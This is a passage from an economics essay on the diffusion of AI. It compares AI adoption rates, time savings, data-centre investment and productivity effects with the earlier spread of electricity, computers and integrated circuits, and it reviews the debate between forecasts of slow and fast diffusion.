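At these rates, 17.5% of firms use AI, but those firms provide 31% of jobs. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found similar shares in real Census data, with 18% of firms using AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when weighted by employment.

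Weighting therefore explains less than Allen supposed, accounting for 14 of the 60 percentage points between the Census Bureau's 18% and the executives' 78%. Some of the rest comes from the definition of AI, since only 54% of the workforce was at firms whose executives reported using large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The Census Bureau asks about the past two weeks, and because its question was narrow for years, respondents may still report only substantial uses. About one in ten say they do not know. Senior managers may feel pressure to say that their company uses AI. If one accountant at a firm sometimes asks a chatbot about tax rules, the firm could reasonably answer either yes or no.

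Surveys of workers differ from surveys of firms partly because they count AI use that firms don't report. In November 2025, about 41% of employed adults said they used generative AI for their job, but the firms that reported using any AI accounted for only 32% of jobs. Even if every employee of those firms used it, 9% of workers would be using it elsewhere. Some work for themselves or for the government, and the Census Bureau's business survey leaves out both groups. Others probably use a chatbot on their own initiative, without their firm counting it as adoption.

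### How much people use it

The 5.3% of working time is an average over all workers, including those who never use AI, and equals about two hours in a 40-hour week. The Harvard tracker puts the time saved at 2.1% of working hours, or about 50 minutes a week. These savings are workers' own estimates, and nobody has checked them against the workers' output.

Few workers use AI every day. Allen reports that in November 2025, 40.7% of employed adults used generative AI for work, 35.2% had used it in the past week, and 12% had used it daily. Stockton reported in Tom's Hardware that a Gallup poll for the first quarter of 2026 found that half of employees used AI at work and 28% used it daily or weekly.

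Bick and colleagues showed each worker the ten most important tasks in that worker's occupation, taken from a government list. Workers marked the tasks they did and the ones for which they regularly used generative AI. According to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), the share of workers using it was at least a fifth in 80% of occupations, but at least half in only 40%. The shares were much lower for individual tasks. At least half of the people who did a task used AI for it in less than 3% of tasks, and the share did not exceed 70% for any task.

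So people who do almost the same work differ widely in whether they use AI. Before these surveys, researchers had mostly predicted adoption from "exposure scores", which rate how well AI could perform each task. Depending on the score used, they explain between 5% and 53% of the differences in AI use between occupations. Clerical workers use AI less than the scores predict, perhaps because of rules on privacy and compliance. Workers with more freedom over how they do their jobs tend to use it more. Bick and colleagues also found that people who start using AI for one task tend to adopt it for others. If learning to use AI is the main obstacle, workers within each occupation should use it for more tasks even after the number of users stops growing.

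AI companies keep records of what users ask for. Anthropic sorts conversations with its chatbot, Claude, by task. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, note that software development, technical writing and analysis make up much of Claude's use. Such records do not rely on people remembering what they did, but they count conversations instead of workers and leave out everyone who does not use the product.

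Data from different chatbots are also inconsistent with one another. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with data from Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, and every pair of sources had a correlation below 0.4. The main reason seems to be that the companies can read a conversation but usually do not know the user's occupation. A lawyer who revises a contract and a scientist who revises an article both look like people editing text. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations were classified as "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that officially include that task. Chatbot data can therefore show that people use AI heavily for writing and programming, but they are a poor guide to which occupations have adopted it.

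### Investment and prices

The economic effects of AI are clearest in construction and equipment. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, describes a steep rise in spending on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. The staff published the paper in November but did most of the analysis in June.

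Companies planned more than $1 trillion of new data centres in 2025, up from almost $300 billion in 2024, according to 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Federal Reserve paper. In the paper's middle scenario, investment connected with data centres reaches an annual rate of more than $880 billion by the end of 2027, over 2% of national output. Shortages could delay this investment. The wait for some of the gas turbines that power data centres has grown from two years to more than five.

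Spending on this scale adds less to the American economy than it seems to, because about half of it goes on imported equipment. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom. Data centres alone had raised national output by about 0.3%. The total was about 0.6% after including the rise in share prices, which encouraged people to spend more. These effects come from higher demand and would fade if the building stopped. The estimate deliberately leaves out any gain in productivity.

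The boom has also raised some prices. Consumer prices for a group of products that includes computers, software and video equipment rose by nearly 8% in the year to March 2026, after falling by about 3% a year for three years. Carollo and colleagues attribute part of the rise to data centres' demand for memory chips and storage, and part to software companies charging for new AI features. In the 1960s and 1970s, by contrast, the price of chips fell as the industry made more of them. A sudden rise in demand can raise a component's price even while the technology improves, and Soto and colleagues report that the price of a given amount of computing on AI processors has continued to fall steeply.

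### Jobs

Carollo and colleagues describe the effects on employment so far as small and mixed. However, in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 16% relative to other groups after large language models appeared, mostly because employers hired fewer people rather than dismissing more. Beginners may be easier to replace because more of their work consists of standard tasks that can be written down as instructions.

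Broader figures show little effect on workers. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* cites a Danish study of administrative records that rules out effects larger than 2% on earnings or hours two years after adoption. The paper also finds no clear difference in job losses, up to the first quarter of 2026, between American industries more and less exposed to language models.

In the paper's economic model, a sudden large improvement in AI's efficiency cuts paid hours by 4.6% within a year, and nothing like that has happened. But if the same improvement spreads over seven years, hours never fall by more than about 0.2%, which is too little to detect in payroll records. The figures would look the same if AI had no effect on total employment.

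### Output per hour

The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in American business was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. That is faster than the 1.1% annual growth in the period after 1973, but slower than the rate of about 2.75% in the late 1990s. Carollo and colleagues think the recent pickup in productivity growth mostly began before generative AI spread, and that AI's contribution is still small. Furman sees slight signs of a contribution "if you squint", but calls them debatable.

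The survey data give a rough idea of how large AI's effect on productivity could be. According to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, time saved rose from 1.62% of working hours in the first quarter of 2025 to 2.16% a year later. If workers turned all the extra time into equally valuable output, output per hour would have risen by about half a percentage point. The true effect is probably smaller, since some people will have used the time to work less hard, and nine in ten executives see no gain. Half a point would also be hard to detect in national figures, which often move by more than that from year to year. Firms' uncounted spending on reorganisation, the cause of the productivity J-curve, could hide part of a real gain.

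In controlled trials, people consistently complete particular tasks faster with AI tools. Soto and colleagues give several reasons why these gains may not show up in the national figures. If a programmer spends 30% of the week writing code and AI makes that part 10% quicker, it saves 3% of the week. The firm may not finish its product any sooner if the delay is in testing or in getting a customer's approval.

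If AI were raising productivity, the industries that use it most should be pulling away from the rest. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that output per hour in the information sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI appeared, and much faster than in the whole economy. But when Soto and colleagues grouped information with finance and professional services, the other highly exposed industries, they found no widening gap. Productivity in the group is growing faster than elsewhere, as it was before generative AI. The information sector also includes companies that make software and AI, so its gains may resemble those of computer makers in the 1990s, whose productivity rose before that of most computer users.

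### AI on the four intervals

AI's progress can be compared with the four intervals by counting from the first usable product, as *AI and the Two Margins of Work* does. The figures for factories and national productivity come from the earlier sections.

| | Electric power in factories | Computers at work | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough to first usable product | 14 years | 6 years | 6 years |
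| First usable product to half of use | about 23 years (half of factory power) | 16 to 26 years (half of workers) | 45% of workers and 24% of firms after 7 years |
| First usable product to faster national productivity growth | 10 to 23 years | 18 years | not visible after 7 years |

AI passed through the first interval, from AlexNet to GPT-2, faster than electricity did and about as fast as computing. GPT-2 is a generous choice for the first product, since few people outside research used it. If ChatGPT is used instead, the interval is ten years, still less than the 15 to 40 years that Mensch found typical of major innovations.

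The second interval ends when a technology makes up half of new purchases, and the third when it makes up half of the equipment in use. For AI, these two points nearly coincide, because a firm can subscribe to a chatbot without scrapping anything, whereas a factory owner had to wait for a steam engine to wear out or accept a loss on it. This is partly why the share of workers who use AI has risen so quickly. That share should pass half in much less time than computers took, although fewer than a quarter of firms report using AI.

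AI's spread looks less impressive next to electricity's when the comparison is based on amount of use. Motors' share of factory power measures how much of the work electricity did, and the nearest equivalent for AI is the share of working hours in which people use it, which is 5.3%. Electric motors supplied about a tenth of factory power eight years after the Niagara line opened. By that standard, AI in its eighth year is no further along than electricity was, and possibly behind. Hours are an imperfect measure because AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, can work while the person who started them does something else.

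AI has not passed the fourth interval, and to have done so by now it would have had to move faster than any of the precedents. Even by Ristuccia and Solomou's early dating, American manufacturing productivity began to accelerate ten years after the Niagara line, and the same interval counted from GPT-2 would end in 2029.

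## Whether AI will follow the earlier pattern

Some researchers expect AI to take decades to change the economy, as steam and electricity did. Others expect it to take years, because AI is software and can do some of the work that slowed the adoption of earlier technologies. They disagree even about how far AI has already spread, since one side counts the people who have tried it and the other looks at how much they use it and for what.

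### The case for slow spread

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their widely read 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will spread slowly. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, not that its effects will be small. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) divides the path from invention to effect into four stages, in which researchers develop methods, companies turn them into products, individuals learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give language models as an example of a method and an AI code editor as an example of a product.

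Each stage has its own speed limit, and the last is the least predictable because it often requires many people to agree. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI tends to speed up steps that were no longer causing the delay because earlier software had already sped them up. In law and science, competition may cancel out the gains. For example, neither side in a lawsuit is better off if both can write twice as many motions.

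Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if its capabilities keep advancing quickly, so they do not think a new model's performance counts for or against their view. *AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) makes an important exception for harmful uses, which could spread faster than productive ones because a criminal can misuse a new capability without waiting for a company to change its procedures.

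They also distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new feature in a day, but that doesn't mean they use it. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. The share rose when OpenAI began to choose the model automatically in 2025. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, then apparently took a year to reach 200 million.

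Steam shows that a major technology can spread slowly, but it is a poor guide to AI's pace. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 could pump water out of mines but was badly suited to turning machinery, and two centuries later farmers still ploughed with horses. Railways even increased the demand for horses at first, because horses carried goods between the station and the farm. But steam spread slowly mainly because engines took so long to become efficient. Coal use per horsepower-hour fell about sixfold in the roughly 130 years between Watt's engine and the early twentieth century. The cost of computing has fallen by about 22% a year, according to an estimate that the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel use. At that rate, a sixfold fall takes a little over seven years.

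Narayanan uses electricity as a precedent, but it fits AI only in part. Factory owners waited for cheap power, for their old plants to wear out, and for engineers who could design new ones. A chatbot costs much the same in every town and replaces no machinery, so only the shortage of expertise and the need to reorganise apply fully to AI. Fiszbein and colleagues found that electricity raised productivity quickly wherever it was cheap, so its forty-year delay probably overstates how long reorganisation alone would take. Computers are stronger evidence against rapid change. They became cheaper everywhere at once, yet American productivity growth did not speed up until 24 years after the first microprocessor.

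*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past inventions. Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that AI is a "normal" technology, say many readers find their thesis almost tautological. It is also hard to test because they decline to describe the world of 2035 or 2045. However, they say they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

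*Lab vs. Life* suggests a more useful distinction between technologies that improve through real use and those that can improve in a laboratory. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after about three hours of playing against itself, but Waymo's driverless cars have needed years of trials on real roads. Similarly, AI that writes programs can learn from automatic tests, while AI that negotiates contracts can learn only after the results of those contracts are known.

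### The cost of checking

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey expects AI to raise productivity less than computers did. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, Frey (2026) argues that a spreadsheet could spread a typing error but did not make up its arithmetic, whereas AI can produce a convincing answer that is wrong. Someone accountable for the result must check it, which often takes the expertise that AI was supposed to replace. Frey calls this the "verification tax". The net gain is the time AI saves in drafting minus the time people spend checking.

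Two studies of AI tools found opposite effects on productivity. In one, an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer-support staff by about 14%, in a job where answers are fairly standard and easy to judge. In the other, experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects took about 19% longer with AI tools, partly because they had to review and correct the output. The programming study tested tools from early 2025, and models have improved greatly since then.

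Chip makers faced a similar problem and overcame it despite very high failure rates. Most of Intel's 1103 memory chips were faulty, but finding and discarding a bad chip cost little. The cost of a good result depends on the cost of an attempt, the cost of a check and the share of attempts that succeed:

cost of a good result = (cost of an attempt + cost of a check) / share that succeed

Suppose a person can do a job for $100, while an AI attempt costs $1. If an automatic test also costs $1 and only one attempt in five succeeds, a good result costs $2 / 0.2 = $10. If each check instead takes $60 of an expert's time, a good result costs $61 / 0.2 = $305. With expert checking, AI is cheaper than the person only when more than 61% of attempts succeed. At 90%, a good result costs about $68.

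The calculation supports Frey for work such as medicine and law, where checks are expensive. It also suggests that AI use could rise abruptly there once models become reliable enough. An increase in a model's success rate from 55% to 65% is small, but it takes the model past the point where it becomes worth using. AI is already well past that point in programming with good automatic tests and in mathematical proofs that a computer can check line by line.

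Frey understates how hard it was to gain from computers. He calls the gains "relatively straightforward" because people could simply replace a slow method with a faster one. But the gains that Brynjolfsson and Hitt measured at large firms took years to appear in full, which suggests that firms also had to make many other changes. Frey raises a more troubling point about the supply of people who can check AI's work. If firms hire fewer junior lawyers and analysts, they will later have fewer senior ones. Employment of young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI has already fallen relative to other groups.

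### The case for fast spread

AI reaches its users over networks and devices that were already in place for other reasons. A power company had to run a wire to every factory, and a chip maker had to wait for customers to redesign their products, but an AI company can improve a product that millions of people already use.

AI may also be able to do some of the work of integrating itself into a business. Earlier technologies needed people to install them, connect them and teach others to use them. An AI agent can write the software that links it to a firm's records, read the firm's manuals and learn its procedures. On this view, a better comparison is an educated immigrant, who can join an economy within months because existing jobs suit a capable person.

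The comparison with a new worker holds only if AI can replace a person in a job, rather than help with some of the tasks. A publisher that uses AI for illustrations can stop hiring illustrators the same day, but an illustrator who uses AI as a tool may take years to learn to use it well. Even a very capable new employee needs permission to sign contracts or see confidential files. AI can shorten the technical part of the work much more than the part that depends on trust, law and negotiation.

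*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) identifies the speed of diffusion as one of three central disputes among forecasters. Language models drafted most of the study for RAND, an American research organisation, whose researchers directed, checked and revised the text. Forecasters who expect rapid diffusion argue that competition between companies and between countries will push everyone to adopt AI, and that highly capable systems will solve their own deployment problems. Those who expect slow diffusion point to regulation, liability, public opposition and the need for robots and factories.

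In a survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, AI researchers' median forecast was that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but that full automation of labour would not come until 2116. The predicted 69-year gap between capability and use is longer than electricity took to raise productivity. It may partly reflect the wording of the questions, which can shift forecasts by ten to fifteen years. The forecasts are also unstable. In a single year, the date for outperforming people had moved 13 years closer and the date for full automation 48 years closer.

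Sarma and colleagues doubt that current evidence can settle the dispute. Fast adoption with little effect on productivity could mean that AI is spreading slowly in the ways that matter, or that it is at the bottom of a productivity J-curve. People who expect rapid diffusion can also argue that today's figures can't be used to learn about far more capable systems. That may be true, but it makes their position as hard to test as Narayanan and Kapoor's.

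### Whether AI speeds up its own progress

None of the precedents would be much of a guide if AI began to improve itself very quickly. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025), which its authors call a rough research note, distinguishes three ways this could happen.

| What AI improves | Main source of delay | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| AI software | Training a new model | About 3 months |
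| Chip technology | Bringing a new design into factories and making enough chips | Many months |
| Chip production | Building new factories | Years |

Forethought expects the largest and most sudden change to be in software. A leading AI company might have a few hundred people working on it, and automation could give the company the equivalent of millions. Estimates of the initial speed-up range from 2 to 20 times, and Forethought calls them very speculative. Experiments would still take time and computing power. Experts interviewed for another study thought hardware might progress only two to four times as fast if AI designed chips 100 times as fast as people do.

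Computers have helped engineers design better chips for decades. This feedback did not lead to runaway progress in hardware, partly because each generation of chips was harder to develop than the last. Even the faster chip progress of the late 1990s raised American productivity growth by only a fraction of a percentage point. Software could follow a different pattern because releasing a new program doesn't require building a factory.

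Evidence from inside AI companies is limited. Sarma and colleagues cite interviews in which AI researchers described AI partly automating time-consuming engineering work. They also report that the length of research-like tasks AI can complete on its own has doubled about every seven months since 2019. In early 2026 they still found it unclear how far AI had replaced human researchers at the leading companies.

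Sarma and colleagues point out that AI companies may need more automation just to keep progress at its current pace, as improvements become harder to find. More automation would therefore not prove that progress was speeding up. Outsiders cannot easily check whether AI is having that effect, because the companies hold most of the relevant records and have reasons to emphasise AI's contribution.

### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope

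The choice of precedent depends partly on what kind of invention AI is. Baily and colleagues consider three earlier inventions. The light bulb gave a temporary boost to growth, the dynamo led to further inventions, and the microscope made research itself more productive, so its benefits could continue for as long as people used it to make discoveries. They conclude that generative AI has features of both the dynamo and the microscope.

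The difference between a one-time gain in output and a permanent increase in growth matters more over a lifetime than over a decade. Suppose an invention like the light bulb raises output by 7% over ten years and then adds nothing more, while one like the microscope permanently adds 0.2 percentage points a year to growth. The second invention would take about 34 years to raise output by as much as the first. Measured growth over the next few years will therefore be of little help in determining which kind of invention AI is.

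Even an invention that helps research, as the microscope did, may not raise growth above its recent rate. Baily and colleagues note that AI has to contribute more than the fading effects of earlier information technology, which are already part of that rate. Some steps in research are also slow. An AI system can propose millions of new materials, but somebody still has to make and test them.

The economist Carlota Perez regards AI as a development within the computer revolution, which she dates from Intel's microprocessor of 1971, rather than as the start of a new revolution. She divides the past 250 years into technological revolutions, each lasting about half a century or more. In each, investors first rush to build the new infrastructure, and the benefits spread widely only after a financial crisis and political reform.

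If Perez is right, AI's quick uptake is unsurprising, because households and firms have had fifty years to buy computers, connect them and learn to use them. AI would be on the later, faster part of an existing adoption curve. However, her sequence contains only five revolutions, and their boundaries are easier to draw in hindsight. An observer in 1965 could reasonably have called the integrated circuit either a late stage of the transistor or the beginning of something new.

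### One formula, two forecasts

Economists have tried to replace analogies with arithmetic. Daron Acemoglu of MIT estimated AI's effect on total factor productivity over ten years by multiplying four numbers:

gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those where AI pays × labour cost saved × labour's share of costs

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different numbers into the same formula and obtained almost ten times the gain.

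| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those where AI pays | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Labour cost saved on them | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of costs | 57% | 57% | 1.0 |
| Gain over ten years | 0.70% | 6.84% | 9.7 |
| Gain per year, percentage points | 0.07 | 0.68 | 9.7 |

Exposure makes the largest difference. Raising only that number from 19.9% to 60% would increase Acemoglu's estimate of the annual gain from 0.07 to 0.21 percentage points. The lower figure comes from a study of which tasks language models could speed up substantially, and the higher one from a study that rated work by the human abilities it requires. The 60% may be too high, since a job can require abilities that AI has and still include many tasks that AI cannot do.

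Aghion and Bunel have the stronger argument on whether AI is cost-effective. The 23% figure comes from a study of computer vision, the analysis of images, at the prices of the time. Using it for ten years assumes that AI will not become cheaper. A similar forecast in 1964 would have kept the price of an integrated circuit at $18.50, but the price fell to $1.16 within nine years. The same study implies that AI would be cost-effective in about half of exposed tasks after ten years if computing costs fall by 22% a year, and in about 80% if they fall by 50% a year.

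The estimates of labour savings come from a handful of trials. Acemoglu averaged a 14% gain in customer support and a 40% gain in writing. Aghion and Bunel added a trial in which programmers did a narrow task 56% faster, and used a later, higher figure for customer support. Acemoglu warned that even his estimate might be too high, because the trials covered tasks that are easy to learn and judge.

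Surveys of workers now allow a rough check on both forecasts. Acemoglu's first three numbers imply that AI would save 1.2% of labour costs after ten years, and Aghion and Bunel's imply 12%. In early 2026, two years into the decade, American workers reported saving 2.16% of their working hours. If that figure keeps rising by about half a percentage point a year, as it did over the previous year, it will reach about 6.5% in early 2034. Multiplying that by labour's share of costs gives a productivity gain of 3.7% over the decade, or 0.37 percentage points a year, about halfway between the two forecasts. However, workers may overestimate the time they save, and the projection relies on a single year's growth.

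Other forecasts vary even more. Haskel and Corrado cite a review in which estimates of AI's contribution to labour productivity growth range from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points a year. *AI Economics* (2026) reports that Anthropic applied the framework Acemoglu used to data on how people use Claude, and estimated 0.7 to 1.8 points.

Aghion and Bunel also made a forecast directly from history. Growth in labour productivity rose by 1.3 points in Europe during the electrification of the 1920s and by 0.8 points in the United States during the computer boom, so they suggest that AI could add a similar amount. This attributes the whole of each rise to the new technology. Growth-accounting studies attribute only a quarter to a half of the 1920s rise in American manufacturing to electricity, and about two-thirds of the rise in the late 1990s to information technology. Applying those proportions would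 reduce the range from 0.8–1.3 points to about 0.3–0.65, which is close to the estimate from the surveys.

The formula leaves out any effect of AI on research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* calls this the formula's most serious fault and argues that even a modest shift towards research that relies heavily on computing could double productivity growth. Aghion and Bunel accept that the omission could make their estimate too low, but add that the estimate could also be too high, because a few large companies control the data and computing power that AI needs and could keep out competitors.

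### The slowest task

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones developed a model in which growth depends on the tasks that are hardest to improve. If production needs many different tasks, and more of one cannot easily make up for less of another, speeding up some of them soon stops helping. The simplest version assumes that every unit of output needs a fixed amount of each task. If AI takes over a share f of the work and does it k times as productively, and people move to the remaining tasks, then

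output multiple = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / k)

| Share of work AI takes over | AI 10 times as productive | AI 1,000 times as productive |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 |

When AI does half the work, making it a hundred times better raises output by only another 10%. But the same formula gives enormous gains once people do little of the work. The argument therefore implies a long period of modest effects, and it rules out explosive growth only if AI remains unable to do some essential tasks. Real firms can usually substitute one task for another to some extent, so the limit is less strict than in the table.

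Jones and Tonetti add another reason why productivity would lag behind adoption, even if firms reorganised instantly. A firm hands a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as a worker, so it saves almost nothing at first. The savings grow because machines improve faster than people do. If a task costs $10 either way and the machine's cost then falls by 10% a year, the firm saves about $4 per task after five years and $6.50 after ten.

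Anthropic's three 2026 scenarios have the economy growing by 2.4%, 5.4% and 15.4% a year. At those rates, it would double in about 29, 13 and 5 years. The simple formula gives an idea of how much work AI would have to take on over a decade to produce each rate. If the economy would have grown by 2% a year without AI, and AI does its share of the work instantly and at no cost, that share would have to be 4% of all work for the lowest rate, 28% for the middle one and 71% for the highest. Because real AI costs money and makes mistakes, it would need to take on more than that. The 2.16% of hours that workers say they save is about half of the lowest requirement and far below the other two.

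The economist Diane Coyle points out that somebody has to buy the extra output. Growth of 15.4% a year would multiply output by more than four in a decade, and households would not want four times as much of everything. They would spend less of their income on whatever AI made cheap and more on things it could not easily supply, such as housing and personal care. American businesses did something similar with computers, which remained a small share of their capital despite enormous growth in computing power. If AI also shifted income from workers to the owners of capital, who save more of it, demand could fall short even for things that people wanted.

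### A component or a new factory

The integrated circuit spread in two ways, at very different speeds. Manufacturers could use it to replace separate parts inside a radio or computer without changing how customers used the product, and this use spread mostly according to price. Office computers built with it raised productivity only after firms changed how they worked.

AI also has uses of both kinds. Baily and colleagues cite Timothy Bresnahan's observation that earlier forms of AI spread first in companies that were digital from the start, where AI could replace existing software or do jobs that nobody had done before. In other companies, the systems around AI also had to change. Current uses can be sorted roughly by how much else must change.

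| Use of AI | What else has to change | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing a doctor's dictation | Very little | A chip in place of several parts |
| Suggesting replies to customer-support staff | Some training | A chip in place of several parts |
| Writing programs that have automatic tests | How programmers review changes | A chip that is cheap to test |
| Drafting court documents | Who checks them, and how | A chip that costs more to test than to make |
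| Approving loans or paying bills without supervision | Permissions, records and legal responsibility | A factory with a motor on every machine |

The uses near the top should spread within a few years of becoming cheap and accurate, much as one family of logic chips displaced another in the early 1970s. Those near the bottom could take far longer. Frey argues that firms will need audit trails and clear standards of care before agents can safely move money or file documents. AEI's *To understand AI adoption focus on the interdependencies* reports that, in some surveys, more than 80% of automation projects fail, often because one part of a company depends on another that has not changed. It says adoption often takes two or three decades and gives telephone switchboards as an extreme case.

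Although the chip was a component, its adoption depended on more than price. IBM kept its older circuits for years because it could not redesign its computers partway through, and television makers gained little from smaller circuits. Some of the chip's most important uses were in new products, such as pocket calculators, rather than as replacement parts in old ones. AI's largest effects may likewise come from firms and services that do not exist yet, and surveys of today's tasks cannot measure those effects.

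AI differs from a component in ways that could slow its adoption. A logic chip had a precise specification, so an engineer knew what it would do and could buy an identical one from another supplier. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, and its maker may replace it within months. Price also matters less. In the example with an expert checker, an attempt cost $1 and the check cost $60, so halving the price of AI would save less than 1% of the total. Better reliability or cheaper checking would help much more. AI also takes over work from employees, who can resist a new system or keep the time it saves for themselves.

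Other differences could speed up AI-driven change. An integrated circuit could take years to reach a finished product because people had to do all the work of fitting it in. AI can already do some of that work. It can also move from one row of the table to another as it improves, while a logic chip never gained new abilities. If agents become reliable enough to take over a whole job within existing rules, AI could do work that now seems to require reorganizing the workplace without that reorganization.
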